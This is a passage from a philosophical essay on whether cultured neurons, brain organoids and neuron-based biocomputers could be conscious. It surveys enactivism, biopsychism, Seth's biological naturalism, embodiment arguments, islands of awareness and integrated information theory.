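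Bacteria do this when they look for food. A bacterium swims in a straight line while the nutrient concentration rises. If the concentration falls, it tumbles at random until it finds a direction in which the concentration rises again. The imaginary paddle-controlling box described earlier, which kept its setting after a hit and picked one at random after a miss, follows almost the same rule. But the box stays intact even if it misses every ball, whereas a bacterium that never finds food can't replace its own parts and disintegrates. So the bacterium meets Di Paolo's condition and the box doesn't, although both are responsive.

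Thompson and Di Paolo belong to a school called enactivism, which bases its theory of mind on this difference. Because a bacterium has to keep itself going, some things are good for it and others bad. The value sugar has for a bacterium, for example, is not one of sugar's chemical properties. Enactivists call this "sense-making", and they think explaining it takes the same concepts as explaining minds (individuality, agency, value), a thesis known as life-mind continuity. Maturana had already written that "living systems are cognitive systems", meaning that they act in ways relevant to their own maintenance. He and Varela did not mention sentience in their original writings on autopoiesis.

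### From needing to feeling

The philosopher Hans Jonas connected life with experience in the 1960s. An organism constantly replaces its material, so it persists only as an activity, whereas a stone can last for a million years without doing anything. For an organism, Jonas wrote, "to be going is its very existence". He concluded that even a single cell has a concern for its own continuation, and that this concern brings value and a subjective point of view into a world that had neither. In his view, the concern is part of how the cell exists, not a separate mental state such as worry.

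It is hard to tell how literally to take "subjective" here, and Varela seems to have changed his mind. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, he said that an amoeba's likes and dislikes made it sentient but that it had no consciousness of pain or pleasure, so he was not using "sentient" in its usual sense. By 2002 he and Andreas Weber, drawing on Jonas, were writing of a "subjective dimension even for the simplest organisms".

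Thompson lays out how an argument from this theory to biopsychism would have to go:

1. A system that must keep producing itself, and regulates itself to avoid falling apart, responds to things as good or bad for it.
2. Every living thing is a system of this kind.
3. Responding to things as good or bad involves being drawn to them or repelled by them, and feeling them as pleasant or unpleasant.
4. So this kind of response requires feeling.
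5. So every living thing is sentient.

He then identifies a problem with the third step. A bacterium can swim towards sugar because the sugar is good for it, without the sugar tasting of anything. Responding to value doesn't by definition involve feeling it, and as far as anyone can tell, the bacterium's chemistry and need for food are enough to explain the swimming. Thompson is as sympathetic to biopsychism as almost anyone in the debate, but he considers the case for it inconclusive.

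Another problem he mentions is that the first step applies to anything that sustains itself in this way, whether or not it is a single organism. That may include immune systems and insect colonies, but few people think of an ant colony as one sentient individual.

Jonas also had a more philosophical argument, which Thompson used in his 2007 book *Mind in Life*. Jonas thought that someone who knew only physics and chemistry would see moving molecules and would not recognise an organism with needs. Humans recognise one because they are alive and know from the inside what that is like. Since this knowledge includes feeling, the argument goes, people are justified in attributing feeling to everything they recognise as alive. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object that this reads human experience into other organisms. A reply, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, says that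 "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own position is open to the same charge. Even if the reply is right, Jonas's argument has a gap, because the ability people use to recognise something may be one that the thing itself lacks, as when they use eyesight to see a stone.

Other biopsychists, such as Arthur Reber and František Baluška, start from biology. They hold that without feeling, the first cells could have had only fixed reflexes and would not have coped with a changing environment. Thompson asks why flexible behaviour should need feeling, and they have no clear answer. Reber and Baluška also point out that anaesthetics, which make people unconscious, stop some single-celled organisms from responding to stimuli. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways and can stop a cell from responding without removing any feeling.

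Norman Cook has suggested that a neuron senses its surroundings when the voltage across its membrane suddenly reverses, which he calls "neuron-level sentience". If he is right, every spike that a microelectrode array records is a moment of feeling. Thompson replies that bacteria, amoebae and plant cells are electrically excitable too. Neurons seem special because large networks of them produce the brain-wide electrical patterns that change between waking and sleep.

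Biopsychism implies that neurons trained on a chip are sentient, but it gives hardly any reason to worry about them more than about other cells. The human kidney cells that Kagan's group used as a control for the Pong experiment would also be sentient, and so would the skin cells used to make stem cells and the bacteria in yoghurt. The view also leaves open whether 200,000 neurons in a dish would be 200,000 small subjects, one larger one, or both. Reber and Baluška think that an animal's cells keep their own sentience while contributing to the animal's. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that a person who hears the roar of the sea must in some way hear every wave. Leibniz's example already includes a single subject, the listener, but a biopsychist would still have to show that there is one in a layer of cells in a dish.

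### Why stop at animals?

In 2007 Thompson tentatively restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems, but he no longer finds his reasons convincing. One reason was that feeling something requires being able to form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with being able to recognise it as one's own.

Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg make a more detailed proposal in *Living and Experiencing* and earlier work. They tie consciousness to the evolution of an open-ended form of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can learn about new combinations of sights, sounds and smells, connect events separated by a gap in time, build one association on another, and revise what it has learned when something good for it becomes bad. They think most vertebrates can do this, as can some octopuses and squid and some insects, including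 honey bees, but nematode worms apparently can't.

They chose this ability because it seems to require several others that many scientists associate with consciousness, such as selective attention and the integration of information over time. On their account, an animal that learns this way is probably conscious, but one that doesn't may be conscious too. The Pong experiment didn't test for anything like this ability, since the cultures faced one simple task and seemed to start over at each session. Even if a culture failed a proper test, that wouldn't show that it feels nothing.

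Thompson objects that there is no agreement that the abilities on Jablonka and Ginsburg's list make up consciousness rather than just accompany it in humans. This leads to a circle, because scientists need a tested theory of sentience to find out which organisms are sentient, but can't test a theory without already knowing which ones are. People then tend to fall back on how things look to them. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote in a 2020 book that when we look at what bacteria do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson remembers the biologist Lynn Margulis showing him her films of microbes, and says he has no difficulty seeing feeling there.

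Taken literally, the animals-only view implies that a culture or organoid has no experience, because neither is an animal. But its defenders base the view on features that animals have, so what it implies about neurons in a dish depends on which feature matters. Some think sentience needs a nervous system that coordinates a moving body, which a culture lacks. Others point to the electrical properties of neurons, which cultured neurons share.

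### Seth's argument

Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* appeared online in April 2025, and many of the replies to it are about AI. One critical reading, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, calls it "probably the most developed case" for a biological approach. Seth argues against the idea that computation is enough for consciousness and tries to explain why life should matter.

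Seth's positive argument starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and uses the errors to correct its predictions. On this account, conscious perception is the brain's current best guess of those causes.

The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart and gut, mainly to control the body. When people stand up, for instance, their blood pressure rises for a moment so that they don't faint. A prediction about the body can work as a target that the body acts to meet. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. That would explain why they are pleasant or unpleasant, whereas seeing a chair is mostly an experience of an object in space. If he is right, prediction in the brain may have originally evolved to keep the animal alive.

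This supports the fairly modest conclusion that human experience can't be understood without considering that humans are living bodies. Seth considers this the easiest version of his view to defend. To argue that only living things can be conscious, he has to appeal to more basic features of life.

Individual cells, including neurons, also have to regulate themselves to stay in working order. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels which suggests that some seemingly spontaneous spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, some of the spikes that a CL1's software interprets as a decision to turn left may serve to protect the neuron. Seth argues that a neuron has no line between program and hardware, because its activity helps keep the cell in existence. A computer's software, by contrast, can be moved to another machine and run as before.

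He then uses Friston's free energy principle to propose that perception in the brain and self-maintenance in the cell are in some physical sense the same process. If so, experience would extend down into metabolism.

The last step is the most disputed, even among people who agree that life matters. Thompson, Di Paolo and Randall Beer have argued that enactivism and the free energy principle are in tension. In their view, organisms and their surroundings keep changing, and an organism need not keep returning to the same states. *Steam-engine naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, objects to his use of these ideas to refute artificial consciousness.

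Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts that consciousness is biological but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation for explaining it. One of his examples is the male funnel-web spider, which can minimize surprises by staying in his den for years and catching whatever walks past. But no female will come to him, so to mate he has to go out into an unpredictable world. Another example is corals, which release their eggs and sperm into the sea. Success depends on good timing, but a coral never receives any signal of whether it succeeded. Both animals act to get something done, regardless of how predictable their later sensations will be.

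Seth answered an earlier version of this objection in his book *Being You*, where he said that living systems must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't about keeping anything the same, and that the spider's body is doing fine in the den. A defender of Seth could say that evolution has built the expectation of mating into the spider, which makes a life without it "surprising". But "surprise" would then come close to meaning anything that natural selection disfavours, and would no longer explain much.

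If Godfrey-Smith is right, Seth loses his argument linking perception to the single cell. He can still point out that neurons mix signalling with self-maintenance, which shows that brains are unlike computers. But he would need another argument to show that this mixing makes experience possible.

### Replacing neurons with silicon

A well-known thought experiment is meant to show that the material of a brain doesn't matter to whether it is conscious. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, and the person's behaviour never changes. It seems absurd that their experience should fade while they keep insisting they feel the same, so the silicon brain must be conscious too.

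Seth's negative case includes several replies to the neuron-replacement argument. Ned Block says the argument assumes its conclusion, because if the material matters, the person's experience would change as the neurons were replaced. Rosa Cao doubts that the replacement parts are possible. For example, neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. If the parts can't behave identically, there is no reason to expect the experience to survive.

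Seth also points out that simulating something usually doesn't produce it. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," he writes. A simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, as adding is, and not a physical process like rain. This doesn't settle which it is, but it puts the burden of showing that consciousness is computation on people who assume that a good enough simulation must be conscious.

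In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd describes the result as a stalemate. The replacement story mainly convinces people who already think that biology is irrelevant. Biological naturalists have given only tentative reasons to think that any particular biological property is necessary for experience.

### What a conscious machine would need

Seth sets out five scenarios for artificial consciousness:

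| Scenario | What consciousness depends on | What it would take to build |
|---|---|---|
| Along for the ride | Computation, which brings consciousness with it as AI gets smarter | More capable AI |
| Theory-based | Particular computations, such as those that share information across a whole system | A deliberate design on ordinary computers |
| Substrate-dependent computation | Computations that only certain materials can carry out | Probably brain-like hardware |
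| Weak substrate dependence | Processes other than computation, such as electrical fields or very precise timing | A material that supports those processes |
| Strong substrate dependence | The living material itself, including its metabolism | A machine that is in some sense alive |

Biological naturalism can take any of the last three forms. For instance, consciousness might be a computation that only living cells can perform. Seth leans towards the strong form, though he says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". He also denies that life has to be based on carbon.

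The table changes a good deal when the machine contains living neurons. In the last three scenarios, an engineer has to find a material that can do what brain tissue does, and a culture is already brain tissue, or at least the same kind of cell. Seth mentions the CL1 in a footnote to a passage on hardware whose workings are tied to its material. He also says that synthetic biology comes closest to a human-made autopoietic system, though he hesitates to count it because people have so far only modified cells, never made one from scratch. That affects whether the system counts as artificial, but its cells are alive either way.

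Cultured neurons are alive, but they may lack whatever else consciousness requires. Seth says that what separates conscious from unconscious life is a challenging question that he will not address. He does hint at an answer when he describes each conscious experience as combining many signals from the body and the world to help the organism survive, which some living things may not need to do. An organoid in a dish usually has neither a body to regulate nor a world to act in. Seth thinks that both are probably very important and perhaps necessary, because his argument starts from the need to stay alive. But he allows that consciousness might be biological without requiring them, and he calls brain organoids "an interesting test case".

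### Is any of this special to life?

Seth's critics have asked whether the properties he lists belong only to living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, finds most of these properties in engineering laboratories. Developers already build AI that works by predictive processing. Some experimental chips run in continuous time, as neurons do, and robots have bodies and move around in the world. With industrial uses in mind, Geoffrey Hinton proposed "mortal computation", in which a program can't be separated from the one piece of hardware it runs on.

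Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they name a specific property, engineers may soon build it, and they will have to call the resulting machine alive or conscious. If they keep switching to whatever engineers haven't managed yet, their theory only tracks the current limits of engineering. Seth could accept the first option, since he already says that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense. But "only living things are conscious" would then be a much weaker claim than it seems, because "living" would include some unusual computers.

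Kleiner defines biological naturalism as the denial of functionalism in a generalised sense. Functionalism in this sense is the claim that some formal description, such as a program or a set of equations, fits all organisms capable of feeling pain, and that they can feel pain because they fit it. If no such description exists, engineers couldn't make a machine conscious by building it to the right plan, since they need a description of what they are building. The definition doesn't explain why living things should be the exception. Kleiner's reason for excluding machines also doesn't apply to biocomputers made from neuronal cultures, because nobody builds these from a formal description. A laboratory supplies the cells and nutrients, and the network grows by itself.

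*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives a firmer answer about what makes living things special, drawing on the biologist Robert Rosen, whose theory of life resembles Maturana and Varela's. It argues that an AI system, a company or an economy may contain a model that predicts the future, but only a living system builds and repairs its own model through its own metabolism. AI needs people to do this work. Current computers cannot do it themselves, but the criterion would not exclude a machine that could manufacture and replace all of its own parts. It therefore limits experience to living things only if such a machine counts as alive.

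Someone might object that data centres have a kind of metabolism, since they take in energy to keep running. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) replies that the hardware has no interest of its own in whether the program survives. It argues that an organism builds its own boundary from the bottom up, while an AI's goals come from outside. The reply explains well how data centres differ from organisms. As an argument about experience, though, it depends on Jonas's idea that an organism has an interest in itself, and so it doesn't show that having needs involves feeling them.

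Two other responses question whether it is useful to draw the line at life. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. Neurons on a chip are one such hybrid. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) holds that the crucial issue is whether an artificial system can be an individual in how it handles information, not whether it is made of biological tissue.

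In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks biological naturalists which of two claims they are making. The first is that computers will never match the general abilities of a conscious animal, such as a frog. He finds this speculative, because most of the abilities that scientists associate with consciousness seem like ones a computer could have. The second is that a computer could match the frog in every such ability and still feel nothing, because it is made of the wrong material. If the second claim is true, consciousness seems to make no difference to anything a mind does. It would also be odd if, among all the intelligent species that may have evolved in the universe, only those made of something like human tissue were conscious.

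Cultured neurons reverse Schwitzgebel's example, because they are made of living matter but have almost none of the frog's abilities. If biological naturalism is a view about what living matter enables an animal to do, a culture that can barely return a ball is a poor candidate for consciousness. If it is instead a view about the matter itself, the culture is a better candidate than any computer, however capable, but a biological naturalist still has to say what else consciousness requires.

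### Testing the claim

Seth has since joined a larger group that tries to compare the rival theories on equal terms. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort the theories by the level of description that each treats as critical, from outward behaviour down to the organism and its environment. They treat biological requirements as limits on what can carry out the relevant organisation. They then combine a person's confidence in each kind of theory with the evidence about a given system. For current language models, the probability of consciousness runs from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The group warns that this is not a measured range. The spread shows how much of the disagreement about computers comes from people's prior beliefs.

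Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has proposed a way to test biological claims about consciousness. If a property is necessary for consciousness, it should be found in every species that shows independent signs of being conscious, such as certain kinds of learning. For example, Nicholas Humphrey thinks consciousness requires warm blood, so finding these signs in cold-blooded animals would count against his view.

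De Weerd raises two difficulties. The first is that a property might accompany consciousness in animals only because it helps with something else. Humphrey himself thinks that warm blood matters because it makes nerves fast and stable, and a machine could be fast and stable without being warm. The second is that the test only works for properties that some animals have and others lack, such as warm blood. Every animal is alive and has a metabolism, so comparing species cannot show whether a conscious animal is conscious because it is alive.

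## The view that neurons without a body have no experience

Every living animal has a body, but neurons in a dish are alive without muscles, a gut or sense organs. Some philosophers think this lack matters more than the fact that the neurons are alive. On their view, an organoid feels nothing, even if only living things can be conscious.

Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, make the most direct argument for this view. The two philosophers write about disembodied organoids, those "completely decoupled from sensory input and motor output", which include most neural organoids. They look for requirements that most theories of consciousness share instead of relying on one theory, because a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories and researchers keep adding more.

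### Two requirements

Their argument has two independent halves:

1. Only a brain that has developed in a body, sensing the world and acting on it, has a genuine chance of supporting consciousness.
2. A disembodied organoid has no such history.
3. Only a system with representations, meaning inner states that stand for something, is a candidate for consciousness.
4. A disembodied organoid is very unlikely to have representations.
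5. So a disembodied organoid is not a plausible candidate for consciousness.

Steps 1 and 2 would support the conclusion on their own, as would steps 3 and 4, so a critic has to answer both pairs. Croxford and Bayne claim to have given strong reasons for doubting that organoids are conscious, not to have ruled it out.

They want the first step to be acceptable even to people who think experience is entirely in the head, such as identity theorists, who hold that conscious states simply are brain states. An organoid has something like brain states, but that isn't enough to show that it is conscious, because many brain states, such as those of deep sedation or dreamless sleep, don't support any experience. An identity theorist therefore needs a reason to think an organoid could have the right kind, and the only brains known to have it belong to animals that have spent their lives sensing and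 moving.

Croxford and Bayne compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never met a written word could conceivably read, but in practice only creatures with long exposure to words can. They support this comparison with evidence from development. Genes lay down the first connections in a fetal brain, and signals from the body and senses then strengthen some and prune others. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after age ten never see sharply and have lasting trouble recognising shapes. People who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as a surgeon removes them, even decades later.

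The cataract evidence is weaker than it first appears, because people who had late operations do see, though badly. Their cases show that early input affects what visual experience is like, but not that a brain without input would have no experience. Their brains also received input from working ears, skin and limbs throughout. Reading is a skill for dealing with something outside the reader, and a defender of organoids would deny that consciousness is such a skill. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, prefer a comparison with heart organoids, which begin to beat once they are mature enough, although they have no blood to pump.

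The other half of the argument relies on two kinds of theory that have little else in common but both require representations for consciousness. Some theories hold that a representation becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for guiding thought and behaviour. Others hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state.

Croxford and Bayne argue that nothing is a representation unless something uses it as one. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it doesn't stand for anything until somebody reads it. In an animal, activity in the visual system can stand for a wall because other parts of the brain use it to steer around the wall. An organoid without a body has no movement to guide, so on this view its activity can't stand for anything in that way.

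One possible objection is that organoid tissue inherits its meaning from the human brain. A person's cortex contains a map of the body, and perhaps the same pattern in an organoid would also represent a body, though falsely. Croxford and Bayne answer that genes specify only a rough version of this map and that signals from the body are needed to complete it. They add that a 3D-printed model of the cortex would have the same layout and represent nothing. This second answer is weaker because activity in one part of an organoid affects other parts, unlike in a plastic model, so a critic could say that some neurons already use the signals of others. Croxford and Bayne accept that organoids might in principle acquire this ability, but they doubt it would happen without input from a body or an environment.

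Integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a kind of causal unity, has neither requirement. Christof Koch, one of its leading advocates, has suggested that certain organoids would probably have enough of this unity to be conscious. Croxford and Bayne point out that the theory also allows for conscious thermostats, so anyone who takes precautions over organoids because of it should do the same for thermostats. This is a problem for basing rules on the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

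### What a vat would have to do

Philosophers have long imagined a brain floating in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer sends it the signals its body used to send. The brain supposedly notices no difference, which suggests that experience doesn't need a body. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, asked what such a vat would actually have to do. (This is the same Evan Thompson who later examined whether all life could be sentient.)

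The vat would first have to keep the brain alive, and a steady supply of nutrients would not be enough. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen, and its needs vary over time and between regions. When a group of neurons becomes more active, more blood flows to it. The brain also adjusts the sugar in its own blood supply, partly by making the adrenal glands release hormones. The neurons would therefore have to control the vat, much as they control the heart and glands in a body.

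It would also have to supply the right signals. To imitate sight, the computer would need to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve, in step with the brain's own commands to move the eyes. Nobody could write these signals in advance, because the brain generates most of its activity itself. By one estimate that Cosmelli and Thompson cite, the brain needs no more than 1% of its energy to deal with demands from outside. They also take an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that even the fastest computer couldn't work out the signals as it went along. They conclude that the brain would need artificial sense organs and limbs under its own control.

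The finished vat would manage the flow of matter and energy that keeps the system going, and it would sense and act on the outside world. Cosmelli and Thompson say that anything that does both is a body, whatever it is made of, so the thought experiment that was meant to remove the body still includes one. They infer that the subject of experience is a whole organism, of which neurons are only one part. A second paper, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011), compares a disembodied brain to a disembodied stomach, which could go through all its usual motions without digesting anything.

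Several philosophers think the body affects experience only through its effects on the brain, which alone produces it. Ned Block holds that if the right brain state came about, even by chance, the experience would come with it. Jesse Prinz notes that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity tracks what a person is experiencing, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Andy Clark suggests that experience may depend on neurons firing within a thousandth of a second of each other, which is too fast for the rest of the body to take part.

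Thompson and Cosmelli reply that all this concerns people who are already awake. It may explain why someone sees a face and not a house, but not why they are conscious at all. To explain that, they look to structures deep in the brain that also regulate the body and constantly exchange signals with it. The reply works well against Prinz, but those structures are made of neurons too. The brain and body could also be very hard to separate without the body being part of what has the experience. Thompson and Cosmelli themselves accept that brain states alone might fix a person's experience, even if nobody could explain those states without mentioning the body. Their argument is therefore most convincing as advice about how to explain consciousness. It supports the claim that isolated tissue feels nothing only if experience is also something organisms do, as digestion is.

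The argument is harder to apply to an organoid than to a brain. It shows how much support an adult human brain would need to work normally, and Thompson and Cosmelli leave open whether cruder signals might be enough for some kind of consciousness. An organoid or a flat culture needs far less support. Cortical Labs' cultures survive on a fixed feeding schedule that doesn't respond to the neurons' activity, so an ordinary vat is enough for this tissue. An enactivist might count that against its having experience, because tissue that regulates nothing has no need for feeling. A critic might say the tissue has shown that it can live and fire without a substitute body.

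Another weakness of the stomach comparison is that it treats the organoid as a removed part. Van Till and Bunnik rely on a similar idea when they object to giving parts the properties of whole organisms. But an organoid never belonged to an organism. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* observes that for an organoid "the whole being is *just* the organoid". The article's concern is that such a being, with no connection to a world, can reveal little about what an illness is like for a person. But if an organoid is already a whole, asking whether it has experiences is not a logical mistake.

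### Dreaming, paralysis and sensory loss

People often have experiences that don't depend on what their senses are receiving, such as seeing faces in a dream. Wood and colleagues cite dreaming and phantom limb pain in arguing that the lack of a body doesn't rule out consciousness in an organoid. Schilling and Krauss (2026) point out in *Can artificial systems become conscious?* that people with locked-in syndrome can remain aware, with their sense of identity intact, although they can hardly move. They add that a long period without action or communication may weaken a patient's sense of agency and disturb their sleep-wake cycle.

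Croxford and Bayne reply that all of these brains developed in a body. They say the same about experiments in which electrical stimulation of the cortex produces an experience. For example, one region at the base of the brain is involved in seeing faces, but nobody has evidence that it would produce any experience if removed and put in a petri dish.

That is a good reply to these examples, but no human case could disprove it, because everyone whose experience scientists have studied grew up in a body. Scientists would see the same cases whether a body were essential for building a conscious brain or merely always present.

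The examples also don't test Thompson and Cosmelli's stronger claim that consciousness needs a living body now, because a dreamer's brain still regulates a heartbeat and a locked-in patient can usually see and hear. A better test would be a brain that doctors had revived after death and kept alive on a machine. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* compares such brains with organoids and considers whether consciousness needs past or present sensory input. It judges a revived brain more likely than an organoid to be conscious, because the revived brain at least developed with normal input.

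| Case | Developed in a body? | Has a body now? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaming person | Yes | Yes |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | Yes | Yes, but can hardly move it |
| Human brain revived after death | Yes | Only if the life-support machine counts as one |
| Disembodied organoid | No | No |
| Culture playing a game | No | Only if the game supplies one |

The revived brain would meet Croxford and Bayne's first requirement, which is about history. Thompson and Cosmelli would call it conscious only if the machine did enough to count as a body.

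Human cases can't settle the matter, so the two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof. Croxford and Bayne put it on anyone who thinks a brain could become conscious without a body. Wood and colleagues put it on the sceptics, because networks possibly related to consciousness are already starting to form in organoids that have never had a body. Those networks are some evidence that the wiring depends less on a body than sceptics suppose. But Wood and colleagues admit that even mature networks might be "empty houses" with no experience in them. They also limit their argument to tissue that resembles several connected brain regions, which excludes the flat cultures that play games.

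### Whether playing a game is enough

Croxford and Bayne exempt some systems from their conclusion, including assembloids connected to a robot or a computer and animals with implanted organoids. Such systems may meet both requirements, and there may be "a strong case" for precautions in making and using them, though whether any of them is conscious would still be an open question. The exemption is important for biocomputing because Cortical Labs and FinalSpark connect neurons to computers. Croxford and Bayne discuss organoids, but the same reasoning would exempt a flat culture connected in the same way.

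Cultures in a closed loop, such as the ones that played Pong, have a simple form of sensing and acting, because their firing affects the pulses they receive next. Reservoir computing doesn't require a closed loop. If software only reads the tissue's responses, the tissue has input but doesn't act on anything.

Even in a closed loop, the cultures' history poorly matches the one Croxford and Bayne describe. Cortical Labs' neurons had been on the chip for two months when the food-finding task began, so many of their connections had formed before they had an environment to respond to. If the comparison with cataracts is sound, the task started late. It was also simple, with only three possible pulse rates, while a single human optic nerve has about a million fibres. Experimenters could start the task earlier and make it more complex, so these objections apply to present cultures and not to every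 possible one.

It is less clear whether the culture has representations. The labels "left" and "right" exist only in the software that reads the spikes, and an engineer could swap them without touching a neuron. In that respect, the spikes resemble seaweed that happens to spell a word. But swapping the labels would change where the character went and what the cells received next. Unlike the seaweed, the culture is affected by the pattern it produces. On a generous reading, the neurons use the pulse rate to steer, and that is enough for a very basic representation.

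Having representations may make a culture eligible for consciousness, but little follows from this, because many machines have them too. Croxford and Bayne remark that people who tie consciousness to representation should worry about laptops and self-driving cars before disembodied organoids.

### What a virtual body would have to provide

The character in the food-finding task has a position, can turn and can smell food. Whether that amounts to a body depends partly on whether a body can be virtual. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes virtual and robotic bodies among the forms that might support consciousness. Schilling and Krauss argue that even a biological brain could in principle have an entirely simulated body and world. They think what matters is a continuous loop in which the brain, body and environment keep changing one another. They point to a simulation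 of a fruit fly's nervous system that began to groom and look for food once researchers connected it to a virtual body.

According to Schilling and Krauss, a virtual body would need to do much more than move around a grid. It would have to send signals about its internal condition and have needs that the brain must keep in balance. The brain would also have to distinguish changes it caused from changes that came from elsewhere. They acknowledge that the brain-in-a-vat story doesn't prove any of this would produce consciousness, since it begins with a brain that is already conscious.

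Thompson and Cosmelli say that the brain's sensing and moving parts must be "real (synthetic, not virtual)", partly because no computer could simulate a human body's signals quickly enough. That reason doesn't apply to a culture with 59 electrodes, because an ordinary laptop can simulate its entire environment. Their other requirement, that the brain help keep itself alive, is harder to meet with a simulation, because neurons need real matter and energy, which simulated food can't provide. A program could therefore give a culture things to sense and do, but the culture couldn't help keep itself alive unless the program also controlled something physical.

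*Beyond Disintegration* (Stendera, 2022) explains that enactivists think a mind requires precariousness as well as self-maintenance and adaptivity. A system is precarious if it will fall apart when it stops maintaining itself. An artificial system could meet these requirements. But a virtual animal that starves and reappears when the program restarts is not precarious, and the neurons controlling it lose nothing when it starves.

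In a hypothetical experiment, researchers connect a culture to a virtual animal within days of placing the cells on the chip. The animal's energy falls over time and rises when it eats. One group of electrodes signals how much energy is left, and another signals where the food is. The culture's firing controls the animal's movements and its heart rate, which affects how fast it uses energy. This would supply much of what Schilling and Krauss ask for. To give the neurons a stake in the outcome, the researchers would also let the virtual energy level control the pump that delivers real nutrients, so a culture that found no food would starve.

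Even then, an enactivist could object that an engineer wrote the rule connecting the food to the pump, whereas nobody had to write a rule to make a bacterium need sugar.

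## The view that isolated brain tissue could become conscious

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and the Milan neuroscientist Marcello Massimini considered whether brain tissue could have experiences while cut off from both a body and the world. They left the question open for organoids, and thought it "not impossible" that surgeons or engineers had already created isolated tissue with experiences. Four years later, Bayne and Croxford argued against organoid consciousness.

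The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The 2020 paper considered three kinds of isolated tissue, and Croxford and Bayne's requirement that tissue have a history in a body counts only against the organoid, because the other two had developed inside an animal or a person. Bayne has continued to study isolated cortex, and in 2025 he, Seth and Massimini helped publish recordings from children whose surgeons had disconnected part of the brain.

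### Losing the connection by degrees

Bayne and colleagues define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that is not shaped by signals from the body or the outside world and cannot be expressed through movement. They approach the idea through people who lose part of the brain's connection to the body and the world. People who go blind can still picture things and see in their dreams. The anaesthetic ketamine can block sensation enough for surgery while the patient has vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the most severe form of Guillain-Barré syndrome, inflamed nerves stop carrying signals, and some patients lose all movement and much of their sensation. Doctors can mistake the condition for brain death, yet some patients who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralysed.

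All these people could later describe what had happened to them, but an island of awareness couldn't, so researchers would have to find it some other way. Bayne and colleagues suggest three places to look.

Three kinds of isolated brain tissue are candidates for consciousness. The first is a whole brain outside its skull. In 2019 a team connected pig brains, up to four hours after death, to a machine that pumped oxygen and nutrients through them. Some synapses became active again, but the team saw no organised activity across the brain. The lack of organised activity proves little, because the fluid pumped through the brains contained a substance that suppresses neural activity. The second candidate is a hemisphere, one half of the brain's cortex, that surgeons have disconnected to stop epileptic seizures but left in the skull with its blood supply. The third is an organoid. Its lack of any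 contact with the outside world counts against its being conscious, but it hasn't suffered the damage that death or surgery does to the other two.

Whether isolated cortex could be conscious depends partly on the role of the structures beneath it. In an intact brain, structures in the brainstem and thalamus keep the cortex awake by constantly sending it activating signals. Bayne and colleagues compare one possible role of these structures to lightning that starts a forest fire. A cigarette could have started the same fire, and electrodes or drugs might similarly replace the missing signals and let cortex alone become conscious. Alternatively, activity in the deeper structures may be part of consciousness itself. An isolated piece of cortex could then never be conscious, though a complete brain in a vat still might be. Cortical Labs' flat cultures and organoids that model only the cortex have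 neither a brainstem nor a thalamus.

### Integrated information and its rivals

*Cerebral organoids* (Lavazza and Massimini, 2018) had already proposed using integrated information theory, which could apply to tissue with no senses or behaviour. The theory is based on two features attributed to every experience. Each experience is specific, because it differs from countless others the person could have had, and unified, because nobody can split it into separate experiences. According to the theory, a physical system is therefore conscious to the extent that it has both many possible states and parts that depend on one another.

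The quantity Φ measures this. Roughly, it is based on how much cutting the system in two would change the way its parts affect each other, using the cut that makes the least difference. If 200,000 neurons sat in separate drops of fluid, cutting between the drops would change nothing, so Φ for the whole collection would be zero. Once the neurons connect, every cut changes something, and Φ rises above zero.

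Lavazza and Massimini chose the theory partly because it allows consciousness to come in degrees, so an organoid could have a little. The theory also holds that consciousness belongs to the system in which integrated information reaches a local maximum, and that the parts of that system are not subjects themselves. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* applies this rule to an organoid implanted in an animal's brain. If the organoid connects well enough with its host, it stops being a possible subject of its own and becomes part of the animal's mind. By the same reasoning, an assembloid could contain one candidate subject or several, depending on how densely its parts connect.

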